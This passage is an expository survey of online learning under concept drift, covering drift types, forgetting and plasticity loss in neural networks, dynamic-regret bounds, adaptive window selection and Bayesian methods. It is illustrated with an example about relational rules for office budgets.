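# Online learning in a changing world and the role of relational abstraction

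## Learning from a stream while the world changes

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which data arrive in sequence and the learner makes a prediction or a decision at every step. Spam filters work this way, as do programs that predict which advertisement a visitor will click. But the process behind the data rarely stays the same, because prices move, people change jobs and companies rewrite their procedures. Researchers call this drift, or concept drift, and it can make a learner that did well last year do badly this year even though nothing in the learner has broken. One proposed way to cope is to learn relations that hold across many cases instead of memorising the cases.

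### The online protocol

In each round, an online learner receives an input, makes a prediction, and then observes the true answer. The loss is a number that measures how far the prediction fell from that answer. The learner then updates its model and waits for the next input.

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), a textbook on the mathematics of the subject, introduces the protocol with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number y between 0 and 1, the player guesses a number x, and the opponent reveals y. The player's loss is (x − y)². A reasonable strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers revealed so far, which requires storing only the running average and a count of the rounds. However, this strategy adjusts slowly when the opponent's numbers change. Suppose the opponent picks 0.2 for a hundred rounds and 0.8 from then on. The player's first guess after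 the change is 0.2, for a loss of 0.36, and after a hundred rounds of 0.8 the guess has risen only to 0.5.

In most machine learning, by contrast, a developer fits a model to one part of a dataset, measures its accuracy on the rest and then puts it to use. The theory behind this procedure assumes that all the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Online learning theory drops that assumption. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in the foreword to Orabona's book, the data may follow no distribution at all, and may even come from an adversary that picks each answer to make the learner fail. Each data point is used first to test the learner and then to train it, which is called test-then-train or prequential evaluation. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) lists further constraints that usually apply. The learner sees each data point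 once, has little time and memory to process it, and must be ready to predict at any moment. Developers also can't rerun the stream to find better settings. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison strategy.

Problems also differ in how much the learner observes after a prediction. In the guessing game, it sees the full answer. In Cesa-Bianchi's example, a spam filter gets user feedback only on the messages it lets through to the inbox, so a change in the messages it blocks can go unnoticed for a long time.

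Large neural networks mostly do not follow this protocol. Developers train a language model, freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) and release it. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the common practice once enough new data has accumulated is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Updating the existing network on the stream would be far cheaper, but whether that works depends on what has changed and how updating affects the network.

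### Kinds of change

The process that generates an input x and its correct answer y has two parts. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the rule that links inputs to answers. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines drift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between two points in time, and classifies it by which part changed. A change in P(x) is called virtual drift, or covariate drift, and a change in P(y | x) is called real drift. *Don't Drift Away* (Cossu, Bacciu and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a lender that predicts loan defaults from income and credit history. If the mix of applicants shifts but a given income and history still carry the same risk, the drift is virtual. If an economic downturn makes the same income and history riskier, the drift is real and the model has to change its rule.

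Virtual drift can still cause errors. A model may have learned only a rough version of the rule in a region where it saw few examples, and its errors show when the stream moves there, even though the true rule has not changed. The remedy is to add new knowledge and keep the old, because the old knowledge is still true. Real drift makes some of the old knowledge false, and a learner that keeps relying on it will continue to make mistakes. In the *Practical Guide*, Cossu and colleagues attribute a split between two research communities to this difference. Work on "continual learning" has mostly studied virtual drift and tries to prevent forgetting, while work on "streaming machine learning" prioritizes fast adaptation and lets old knowledge go.

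Real drift may affect every input or only a few. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes two products, each with a defect rate of 10 percent. The factory then improves one product, lowering its defect rate to 5 percent, while the other's stays the same. In the extreme case, only a single fact changes. After a town elects a new mayor, the same question, "Who is the mayor of this town?", has a new answer, but nearly everything else a learner knows about the town is still true.

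Distributions alone do not show why an answer changed, so *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by its cause. The paper describes the data with a structural causal model, in which a function called a mechanism computes each variable from its direct causes plus some noise. Drift can change the variables at the root of the model, a mechanism, or the graph of which variables depend on which. In one example, severely ill patients receive a treatment more often and recover less often. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as it did before. A learner given only treatments and outcomes would treat this as a change in the rule.

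The speed of change also matters. Webb and colleagues give a market crash as an example of abrupt drift and a recession as an example of slower change. Terms for slow change vary. Many authors reserve "gradual" for a period in which old and new conditions alternate, and "incremental" for a steady shift through intermediate states, but the simpler sense of "gradual", change in many small steps or over a long overlap, is enough for most of what follows from the distinction. Some conditions also recur, as seasons do. A person may use a phone app one way at home and another at work, switching twice a day. If a learner discards old knowledge at every such change, it has to keep relearning the same things. The opposite mistake is to adapt to something that will be gone tomorrow, such as an online shop's sales figures during a one-day sale.

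### What long training does to a network

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a neural network trains on new data. It happens because the same weights store old and new knowledge, so an update for one fact disturbs others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and it is easy to reproduce. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits, and each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated. This is a variant of experience replay, which means training again on past examples while learning new ones. However, models already near their storage capacity had to lose old knowledge to take in new. Some knowledge that seems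 forgotten is still stored. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a network facts about invented people and then trained it only on facts about new ones. Recall of one group of the old facts collapsed, partly returned although the network never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. The researchers traced the collapse to a shift in all the stored representations together, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Only the later decline, caused by small changes to individual facts, was a true loss. A single test soon after an update can therefore make the damage look much worse than it is.

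Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training, whereas forgetting is the loss of what it has already learned. To measure plasticity loss, Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of equally hard tasks, each of which required a network to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Language models show a milder form. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation and periodically tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Most models got better at this at first, but all of them eventually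 got worse. Larger models declined later, though with diminishing returns; by their fitted curve, doubling the number of parameters delays the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also declined, so drift cannot be the only cause. Abrupt drift does seem to make it worse. When Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next, plasticity loss shrank substantially. They argue that most real change is gradual, as when the slang sense of "sick" spread alongside the old one. That is fair for language, but less reassuring for facts about who holds an office, which tend to change overnight.

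### Instances, relations and the Lisbon office

Suppose Ana runs a company's Lisbon office, and the company has a rule that whoever runs an office signs its budget, so Ana signs the Lisbon budget. Ana, the office and the budget are entities, the people, places and things that facts are about. "Runs" and "signs" are relations. A triple is a fact written as entity, relation, entity: (Ana, runs, Lisbon office) or (Ana, signs, Lisbon budget). Each of these facts is an instance, a concrete example involving particular entities. The rule is a relational abstraction, which represents how entities are related without specifying which entities they are: if X runs office Y, then X signs the budget of Y. In *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026) produce such abstractions by masking the names in a text, an idea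 they take from research on human analogy.

A memoriser stores the triples it has seen, while a rule learner stores the rule and who runs each office. As long as Ana keeps her job, both give the same answers about Lisbon, so no test on past Lisbon budgets could distinguish them.

Then Ben replaces Ana, and both learners receive the announcement. The rule learner infers at once that Ben now signs the budget. The memoriser records that Ben runs the office but still stores "Ana signs", which it corrects only after making a mistake and seeing Ben's signature. The gap between them widens with every duty attached to the post. If the head of an office also approves leave and hires staff, one appointment makes three of the memoriser's other triples false, whereas the rule learner, if it holds a rule for each duty, needs to change only one triple. It must still make that change, because a learner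 with a perfect rule and an outdated list of managers will answer "Ana".

In the causal terms of Barboza and colleagues, Ben's appointment changes a root variable, who runs the office, but not the mechanism that determines who signs, so it is a change in the inputs. For a memoriser that treats "Who signs the Lisbon budget?" as a separate question, the appointment causes real drift, because the same question now has a different answer. The kind of drift a learner faces therefore depends partly on how it represents the world, and a good abstraction can turn a change in the rule into a change in the inputs, which is easier to adapt to.

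Suppose next that head office takes over all the budgets. The person who runs an office no longer signs for its budget, so the rule is now wrong. Both learners are wrong about Lisbon, but the rule learner will also be wrong about new offices. If the company opens an office in Porto under Carla, the memoriser has no stored answer about Porto's budget, while the rule learner will name Carla, even though it has never seen her sign anything.

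Either learner could recover better from a change. If the company has forty offices, the memoriser must correct forty triples as it comes across them. The rule learner can correct all forty by rewriting one rule, provided that it treats the first unexpected signature as evidence against the rule rather than as an exception. But one signature is not enough to tell which it is. If head office had taken over only Lisbon, rewriting the rule would have made thirty-nine correct answers wrong, while the memoriser would have kept them. And if Ben had signed for just a week while Ana was on holiday, neither learner should have changed anything.

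Some relations can be expected to last longer than others. Rahmati and colleagues use the example that two people with the same mother are siblings, which follows from the meaning of the words and stays true as new people are born. The budget rule holds only until head office changes it. Abstraction should therefore help when relations change more slowly than their instances, and it may do harm when the relations themselves change. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how large the help and harm are, and whether a learner can tell from the stream alone if the instances or the relations have changed.

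## How well a learner can follow a moving target

The running average adapted slowly in the guessing game after the opponent switched from 0.2 to 0.8, but whether its regret reflects this depends on the strategy it is compared with. Suppose the game lasts 200 rounds, the switch comes halfway, and the player's first guess is 0.2. The running average loses nothing in the first hundred rounds and about 18.1 in the second hundred. The best single guess for the whole game is 0.5, which loses 0.09 every round and 18 in total, so the running average has a regret of only about 0.1 relative to it. The regret is about 18.1 relative to a strategy that guesses 0.2 before the switch and 0.8 after it, because that strategy loses nothing.

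### Static regret, dynamic regret and path length

Let T be the number of rounds, xₜ the learner's decision in round t, and fₜ(x) the loss that a decision x would bring in that round. Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight:

static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

The sums run over all T rounds. If static regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed decision or falls below it. This guarantee is strong in a stable world but weak when every fixed decision is poor. The lecture notes *CS292F Convex Optimization* (Amani Geshnigani, 2020) give the example of a target that moves steadily from 0 to 1, so that fₜ(x) = (x − t/T)². The best fixed guess is about 1/2, and its total loss is about T/12. A learner can keep its static regret to order log T here and still be far from the target most of the time.

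Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, founded the line of work that deals with this problem. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of decisions u₁, …, u_T that may change from round to round:

dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

Static regret is the special case in which all the uₜ are equal. At the other extreme, each uₜ is the best decision for its own round, and no learner can match that in general. In another example from the lecture notes, a fair coin decides in each round whether the loss is (x − 1)² or (x + 1)². A sequence chosen after the flips has zero loss. A player who knows that the coin is fair can do no better than guess 0 and lose 1 every round, which gives a dynamic regret of T after T rounds. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) add in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* that a learner should not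 try to match the sequence of per-round best decisions when the data are noisy draws from a fixed distribution, because those decisions mostly reflect the noise.

A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on how much the comparison sequence moves. The standard measure is its path length:

P_T = ‖u₂ − u₁‖ + ‖u₃ − u₂‖ + … + ‖u_T − u_{T−1}‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. A sequence that moves once from 0.2 to 0.8 has a path length of 0.6. The steadily moving target takes a new value in every round, yet its path length is just under 1. The coin-flip sequence jumps a distance of 2 in about half the rounds, so its path length is about T. (A return to an old value adds as much as a move to a new one.)

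The results below hold for every comparison sequence at once and assume nothing about how the data change. The learner's total loss is at most the loss of any given sequence plus a term that grows with that sequence's path length. In the coin game, the informative comparison is the fixed guess 0, whose path length is zero.

### Online gradient descent and its bound

Zinkevich's setting, now called online convex optimization, requires both the set of possible decisions and the losses to be convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a straight line between two points on the graph of a convex loss never runs below the graph. Most results also assume that no two decisions are farther apart than some distance D, and that the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss's fastest rise, is never longer than some G.

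Online gradient descent takes a small step downhill after each round:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − η gₜ]

Here gₜ is the gradient of fₜ at xₜ, η is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the set to the nearest point in it. In the guessing game the gradient is 2(xₜ − yₜ), so each step moves the guess towards the number just revealed. The running average follows the same rule with a step size of 1/(2t), which shrinks each round, so by round 100 the average hardly moves. With a constant step size of 0.05, the player would close a tenth of the remaining gap in each round after the switch and lose about 1.9 in total instead of 18.1.

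The proof of the general bound follows the squared distance between the learner and the comparison sequence. Convexity implies that the learner's excess loss in one round is at most the gradient multiplied by the gap between the two decisions:

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(uₜ) ≤ gₜ · (xₜ − uₜ)

The update rule then links this product to the distance. Expanding the square, and using the fact that Π never moves the learner away from a point inside the set, gives

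gₜ · (xₜ − uₜ) ≤ (‖xₜ − uₜ‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2

When the learner does much worse than uₜ in a round, its update brings it much closer to uₜ. The distance cannot shrink forever, so the number of such rounds is limited.

But in the next round the comparison is with uₜ₊₁, which may lie farther away. Replacing uₜ by uₜ₊₁ raises the squared distance by at most 2D‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖. When the inequalities for all rounds are added up, each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels. What remains is

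dynamic regret ≤ D²/(2η) + D·P_T/η + ηG²T/2

Ignoring the constants D and G, this bound is of order (1 + P_T)/η + ηT. A larger step size η shrinks the first term, because the learner catches up with a moving target sooner, but increases the second, because the learner overreacts to each loss. The two terms are equal at η = √((1 + P_T)/T), which gives a bound of order √(T(1 + P_T)).

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the path length is 99. A developer who expects a stable world would set η = 1/√T = 0.01, which is the right choice when P_T is 0. The first term is then 100/0.01 = 10,000. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 10,000 for any learner, so the bound is useless. With the tuned step size, √(100/10,000) = 0.1, each term adds 1,000 to the bound, or 0.1 per round. The table gives the sum of the two terms for three step sizes.

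| Path length P_T | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,010 | 10,001 |
| 99 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 9,999 | 1,000,100 | 101,000 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the comparison sequence moves about one unit per round, and the bound exceeds 10,000 even with the best step size. When P_T is of order T, no useful guarantee remains. Slow but steady drift causes a milder version of the same problem. If the target moves 0.01 per round, the bound on the average excess loss stays at about 0.1, however many rounds the learner plays. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) handles this case by bounding the gap to the best decision in each round, in place of a guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T. It assumes that the losses change gradually.

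No algorithm can improve on √(T(1 + P_T)) by more than a constant factor for convex losses in general. Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved this by dividing the rounds into blocks and using an older result, that an adversary can force a static regret of order √L in any L rounds. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin flip decides in each round whether the loss rises or falls with x. The learner's expected loss is the same whatever it does, but after 100 flips one side typically leads by about 10, and a fixed decision chosen in hindsight can take advantage of that lead. With 100 blocks of 100 rounds, the comparison sequence can use the best fixed decision for each block, moving at most 99 times. The learner falls behind by about 10 in each block and about 1,000 in all, which matches the upper bound.

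### Several step sizes in parallel

The tuned step size depends on P_T, which nobody knows in advance. P_T also differs from one comparison sequence to another, and the guarantee should hold for all of them. Zhang, Lu and Zhou solved this with an algorithm called Ader, which runs several copies of online gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough, with step sizes from about 0.02 to 2.4 if D and G are both 1. Whatever P_T is, at least one copy has a step size within a factor of two of the best.

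The learner plays a weighted average of the copies' decisions. After each round, Ader multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−α × loss), where α is a fixed rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so weight shifts toward copies with lower losses. Because the losses are convex, the loss of the averaged decision is at most the weighted average of the copies' losses. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any given copy by at most about √T, times a factor that grows extremely slowly with P_T. The best copy has a dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P_T)), so the learner does too, without knowing P_T.

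The basic version computes a gradient for every copy in every round. An improved version replaces each loss with its linear approximation at the decision the learner played, so all the copies can use the same gradient. For a convex loss, regret on the approximation is never smaller than regret on the loss itself, so any upper bound on regret for the approximation also holds for the original loss.

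Even an optimal bound of this kind describes the worst case, and some changing problems are easier. When the losses are smooth and their gradients change little from one round to the next, the last gradient predicts the next one well. Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, proved bounds on dynamic regret in which the total squared change in the gradients replaces T in the leading term. Their bounds also don't require a fixed limit D on the set of decisions.

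Ader weights each copy by its total loss since the first round. After a long calm period, the copies with large step sizes have accumulated losses and carry little weight, although they are the ones the learner would need after a sudden change. Regret over the whole game can still be low even if the learner does badly for a stretch.

### Low regret on every stretch of time

Interval regret is static regret measured on one stretch of consecutive rounds, against the best fixed decision for that stretch. Some algorithms keep it at the order of √L, ignoring logarithmic factors, on every stretch of L rounds at once, and no algorithm can do better for convex losses in general. This guarantee is attractive to users of a deployed system because, in the hundred rounds after a change, the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed decision for those rounds, regardless of what happened before.

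Good performance on every stretch implies good performance against a moving target when the changes are abrupt. If the comparison sequence stays fixed for 100 rounds at a time, the learner's regret is about 10 on each of the 100 stretches and 1,000 in total. Slow movement is harder to follow, because a fixed decision only approximates the sequence on each stretch. Longer stretches make the approximation worse, while shorter ones are more numerous and each adds its own regret. In *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025) showed how to convert regret on stretches into regret against a moving target for learners that observe only a noisy value of their own loss and no gradient. The best choice of stretch length gives a bound of order P_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is about 2,150 for the worked example instead of 1,000. They also gave an algorithm that reaches this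 order for general convex losses, but it is too slow to run on large problems.

*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, September 2026) proved that no argument can close the gap completely, although many researchers had assumed a better argument would. In its counterexample, the decisions lie in a disc of radius 1, and the target alternates between two points on the rim, a small distance 2δ apart, staying at each for a block of rounds. On a stretch of L rounds within one block, a single decision matches the target perfectly, but the guarantee still allows a regret of √L, and these regrets add up over many short stretches. On a longer stretch, the guarantee allows less regret per round, but the stretch includes both targets. Because the rim is curved, any single point in the disc loses at least about δ²/2 per round against one of them.

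Wang, Zhao and Zhou chose δ to make both problems equally severe, and showed that a learner can have optimal interval regret on every stretch but still have a dynamic regret of order P_T^(2/5)·T^(3/5). This is about 1,600 in the worked example. The ratio of this regret to the optimum is the tenth root of T/P_T, which reaches ten only when T is ten billion times P_T. The result concerns what follows from the guarantee alone, and does not show that any algorithm in use performs this badly.

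The counterexample depends on the rim being curved. For linear losses and a fixed set of decisions, the same researchers proved that optimal interval regret implies optimal dynamic regret exactly when the set has flat sides and finitely many corners. A square meets this condition, and so does the set of all ways to divide probability among a few options, which is the decision set in the common problem of choosing whose forecast to trust.

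For all other convex sets, the learner can instead run an interval-regret algorithm on a ball with twice the radius of one that encloses the real decisions. When the algorithm proposes a point outside the real set, the learner plays the nearest permitted decision and feeds the algorithm a substitute loss, chosen so that the regret on the substitute is never smaller than the real regret. The larger ball allows the proof to approximate the moving target with fixed points outside the real set. On the disc, a point just beyond the rim and midway between the two targets does as well as either of them. With this change, the learner has a dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P_T)) up to logarithmic factors, though with larger constants.

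### Faster rates for curved losses

The lower bound of √(T(1 + P_T)) relies on linear losses. Many losses used in practice curve upwards around their minimum, including the squared loss of the guessing game and the logistic loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no predictions. Strongly convex losses curve in every direction at least as much as some fixed parabola, while exp-concave losses need to curve only in the direction of their gradient. Static regret for both kinds can be as low as the order of log T instead of √T.

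Dheeraj Baby and Yu-Xiang Wang showed in 2021 that curvature also helps against a moving target, giving dynamic regret of order T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. In the worked example, this is about 460 instead of 1,000. The advantage is proportionally larger when the target moves less. For a path length of 1, the figure is about 22 instead of 140.

*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest account of where these exponents come from. It starts from switching regret, which compares the learner with a sequence that stays constant for long periods and occasionally jumps. On curved losses, existing algorithms have a switching regret of only about (log T)² per constant piece. These algorithms can be applied to a continually moving target by approximating it with a sequence that stays put until the target is a distance ε away and then jumps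 to it. This takes at most P_T/ε jumps. Because the target can be any sequence, it may lie on a slope of the loss, where an error of ε adds an amount proportional to ε to the loss in each round. The error would add only about ε² if the target were always at the minimum, where a curved loss is nearly flat. With the linear error, the resulting bound is √(T·P_T), no better than for losses without curvature.

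Their solution, found with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, is to let the approximating sequence jump at random. If the target moves by 0.01 and ε is 0.2, the sequence stays where it is with probability 95 percent. Otherwise it jumps to a point 0.2 beyond the target's previous position, in the direction of the move. It sometimes lags behind the target and sometimes overshoots, but its average position in every round equals the target's. The errors proportional to ε therefore cancel on average, leaving an error of order ε² per round. The total is about P_T/ε for the jumps plus Tε² for the error. These two terms are equal when ε is the cube root of P_T/T, and each is then T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3). In the worked example, ε is about 0.21 and the sequence jumps about 460 times.

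The random sequence is used only in the proof. The learner runs an ordinary switching-regret algorithm on substitute losses over an enlarged ball, much as in the repair for interval regret. For losses without curvature, the substitute losses are linear, so the errors cancel completely and the same argument gives a regret bound of √(T(1 + P_T)).

These bounds also depend on the number of parameters, d, and much recent work has tried to reduce its effect. For exp-concave losses, the factor was d^(10/3) in the work of Baby and Wang, or about 2,150 for a model with ten parameters. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduced it to d. Its learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, gives more weight to settings that predict well, and after each round mixes in a small share of the distribution it started with. This keeps every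 setting probable enough for the learner to return to it, and the method needs no estimate of P_T. For general exp-concave losses, however, it requires a projection that takes a lot of computation. Wang, Yang and colleagues reached d^(2/3) with an efficient algorithm, and their bound for strongly convex losses does not depend on d.

### What counts as movement

Path length counts predictable movement the same as unpredictable movement. Zhang, Lu and Zhou give the learner a model Φₜ of how the target moves and replace the distance from uₜ to uₜ₊₁ with the distance from Φₜ(uₜ) to uₜ₊₁, so that only departures from the forecast add to the path length. The bound keeps its form if the model never pushes two points farther apart. Wang, Zhao and Zhou obtain a similar gain without supplying a model, by measuring changes in the target's velocity. For the target that moves steadily from 0 to 1, the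 bound based on path length grows as T^(1/3), while the one based on changes in velocity grows only logarithmically, because the velocity never changes.

All of these guarantees require convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so for language models the bounds are at best a guide to which factors matter. According to *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026), work on dynamic regret for non-convex losses relies on extra assumptions about the problem or on an oracle, a subroutine that solves a hard optimization problem on demand. The theory also assumes that a gradient step works as well in the last round as in the first, which is not true of networks that lose plasticity.

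Even where the bounds hold, they don't specify which parameters the learner should have. The path length is a distance between parameter settings, so the same event in the world can produce a long move in one representation and a short one in another. Path length also depends on how one measures distance. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) notes that adding up the changes in each parameter can give a path length up to √d times the straight-line distance. It also describes an existing method that turns dynamic regret into static regret in a larger space, where the geometry used to measure movement is part of the design. The form of the bounds suggests that a good abstraction could lower dynamic regret by shortening the path, but none of these works tests this by comparing relational representations with others.

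The Lisbon office example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a learner stores each fact as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the person it concerns and a 0 for everyone else. When Ben replaces Ana, the rule learner changes two entries in one row, so it moves a distance of √2, or about 1.4. The memoriser must also change the rows for the three duties attached to the post, so it changes four rows and moves √8, or about 2.8. The rule learner's path is half as long, but regret grows only with the square root of the path length. Over a long series of such appointments, the rule learner's regret bound would therefore be about 30 percent lower, or about 37 percent lower with curved losses. Larger reductions require rules that cover many more facts.

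These bounds limit only the learner's excess loss over the comparison sequence, whose own loss also depends on the representation. If head office takes over only the Lisbon budget, no setting of a single budget rule is right for all forty offices. The best comparison sequence then barely moves but keeps getting Lisbon wrong, and a learner with low dynamic regret can do the same.

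## How much past data to use, and when to start again

The step size of online gradient descent also determines how fast old data lose influence. With the constant step size of 0.05 in the guessing game, a number from 22 rounds ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. A learner can control this more directly by training only on a window of the r most recent examples.

### The best length for a window

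Unlike regret theory, the theory of windows assumes that each example is drawn independently at random, from a distribution that may change at every step. The learner sees only one example from each step's distribution and has to predict well under the current one.

A short window gives a noisy picture of the world. This statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, as the error of an opinion poll does when more people answer. A long window lets in data from distributions that no longer apply, which causes drift error. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step, the drift error is at most about Δr. Leaving out constants, the total is

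error = 1/√r + Δr

and it is smallest at r = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3). For a drift of 0.0005 per step, the best window is 100 examples, with an error of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. For a drift of 0.0000005, it is 10,000 examples, with an error of 0.015. The table shows what happens if a learner uses the wrong window.

| Drift per step | Error with a window of 100 | Error with a window of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.15 | 5.01 |
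| 0.0000005 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

Suppose the larger drift is in who runs each of a company's offices, and the smaller one is in which duties go with the post. A learner could then use a hundred times as much data for the relation as for the facts, and its error on the relation would be ten times smaller. This example assumes that the relation changes more slowly than the facts, which the formula does not guarantee. If head office reshuffled duties every month while managers stayed for decades, the facts would get the longer window. The formula also assumes noisy evidence, whereas one announcement can settle who runs the Lisbon office.

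David Helmbold and Philip Long studied learning under drift in 1991, and in 1992 Peter Bartlett introduced the assumption of a known limit Δ on the drift per step. Long showed in 1998 that, under this assumption, the best achievable error for yes-no classifiers is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). The VC dimension ν is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Mehryar Mohri and Andrés Muñoz Medina extended the theory to other kinds of predictor in 2012. They measured drift by discrepancy, the largest change in average loss for any available predictor, so a change that affects no predictor's average loss does not count as drift.

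Long's formula suggests another possible advantage of relations. A table that stores a separate yes or no for each of forty offices has a VC dimension of 40, while a single yes or no for all of them has a VC dimension of 1. At the same rate of drift, the single rule's error is about 3.4 times smaller, because every office supplies evidence for it. But like dynamic regret, the formula counts only error beyond that of the best available predictor, so it leaves out the single rule's errors on any exceptions among the offices.

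### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

These methods need Δ in advance, and a learner with one draw from each distribution often cannot estimate it. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solved the open problem of learning without Δ by giving an algorithm that chooses a near-optimal window from the data alone.

The algorithm chooses how many recent examples to train on without estimating the drift. It starts with r = 1 and compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If the discrepancy between the two samples is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper bound on the statistical error, the algorithm doubles r and repeats the test. Otherwise it stops and trains on the latest r examples.

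Doubling the window is safe when the test passes. Twice the data cuts the statistical error by about 29 percent, and the proof's error bound multiplies that error by 21, so the statistical term falls by about 6.1 S(r). The measured discrepancy between the two windows is at most 4S(r), and adding both sampling errors puts the true discrepancy at no more than about 5.7 S(r). The drift error therefore rises by less than the statistical term falls. If the test fails, some distribution in the latest 2r steps must differ from the current one by more than S(r). Any longer window would include that distribution, so its guarantee could not be much better.

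Besides independent draws, the algorithm needs a known bound on the statistical error, which must shrink as 1/√r for all available predictors at once. It must also compute the discrepancy between the two samples. For yes-no classifiers, it can do this by flipping the labels of the newer half of the examples and finding the classifier that best fits the altered data. A good fit means the two halves follow different rules. Finding the best classifier exactly is intractable for many kinds of model, and an approximation that is off by a factor α can weaken the guarantee by a factor of order α².

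Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

min over r of [ C₁/√r + D(r) + C₂√(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r) ]

C₁ and C₂ depend on the set of predictors, and D(r) is the largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any of the latest r distributions. The last term, which grows very slowly relative to 1/√r, is the extra error from not knowing the drift. For yes-no classifiers, there is also a proof that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If nothing drifts, the learner does about as well as one set in advance to use all its data.

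D(r) measures distance from the current distribution, whereas path length adds up every move. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the correct labels of a small share of inputs flip back and forth. The distribution moves by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from the current one. With Δ = 0.0005, a method that chooses its window size from Δ can only guarantee an error of about 0.08, ignoring constants. The adaptive algorithm's guarantee approaches 0.0005 as data accumulate.

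The constants are large enough to matter in practice, and the theorem does not guarantee a fast response to a sudden change. Suppose the learner tracks the share of "yes" answers, and every answer is "yes" after a long run of "no". Even if S(r) is only 1/√r, which is smaller than the algorithm prescribes, the test does not fail until the 91st "yes".

In this form, the algorithm also uses a worst-case value for the statistical error. To estimate how often each of k items occurs, it uses an error of √(k/r), so it must know k. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out that an online retailer's range of products changes over time, so k is neither fixed nor known. His version estimates from the data how difficult the distribution is to learn. If a shop lists 10,000 products but nearly all sales come from 100 of them, the statistical error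 is closer to √(100/r), about ten times smaller. His version also allows for items that have never been seen before, as any learner must when new people take over offices.

The learner still uses one window for every fact. If Lisbon supplies one example in forty, a change there shifts any predictor's average loss by at most 0.025, and the test may miss it for a long time. When the test does detect a change, the learner drops its old data about all the offices, including those that didn't change. If the predictors consider only whether the signer runs the office, their loss is the same before and after Ben replaces Ana, so the discrepancy is zero and the window can keep growing.

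### Modelling the change itself

A window gives each old example either full weight or none. Bayesian learners can discount old data partially, because they keep a probability distribution over the model's parameters and can widen it when the world may have changed. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes many such methods in a common framework called BONE.

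BONE separates three modelling choices. The measurement model predicts an output from an input and the current parameters, and may be a neural network. An auxiliary variable describes how the process changes, for example through the run length, which is the number of steps since the last abrupt change. The conditional prior is the distribution over the parameters before the next example arrives, given the value of that variable. A designer must also choose one algorithm for updating the parameters and another for weighting the possible values of the auxiliary variable.

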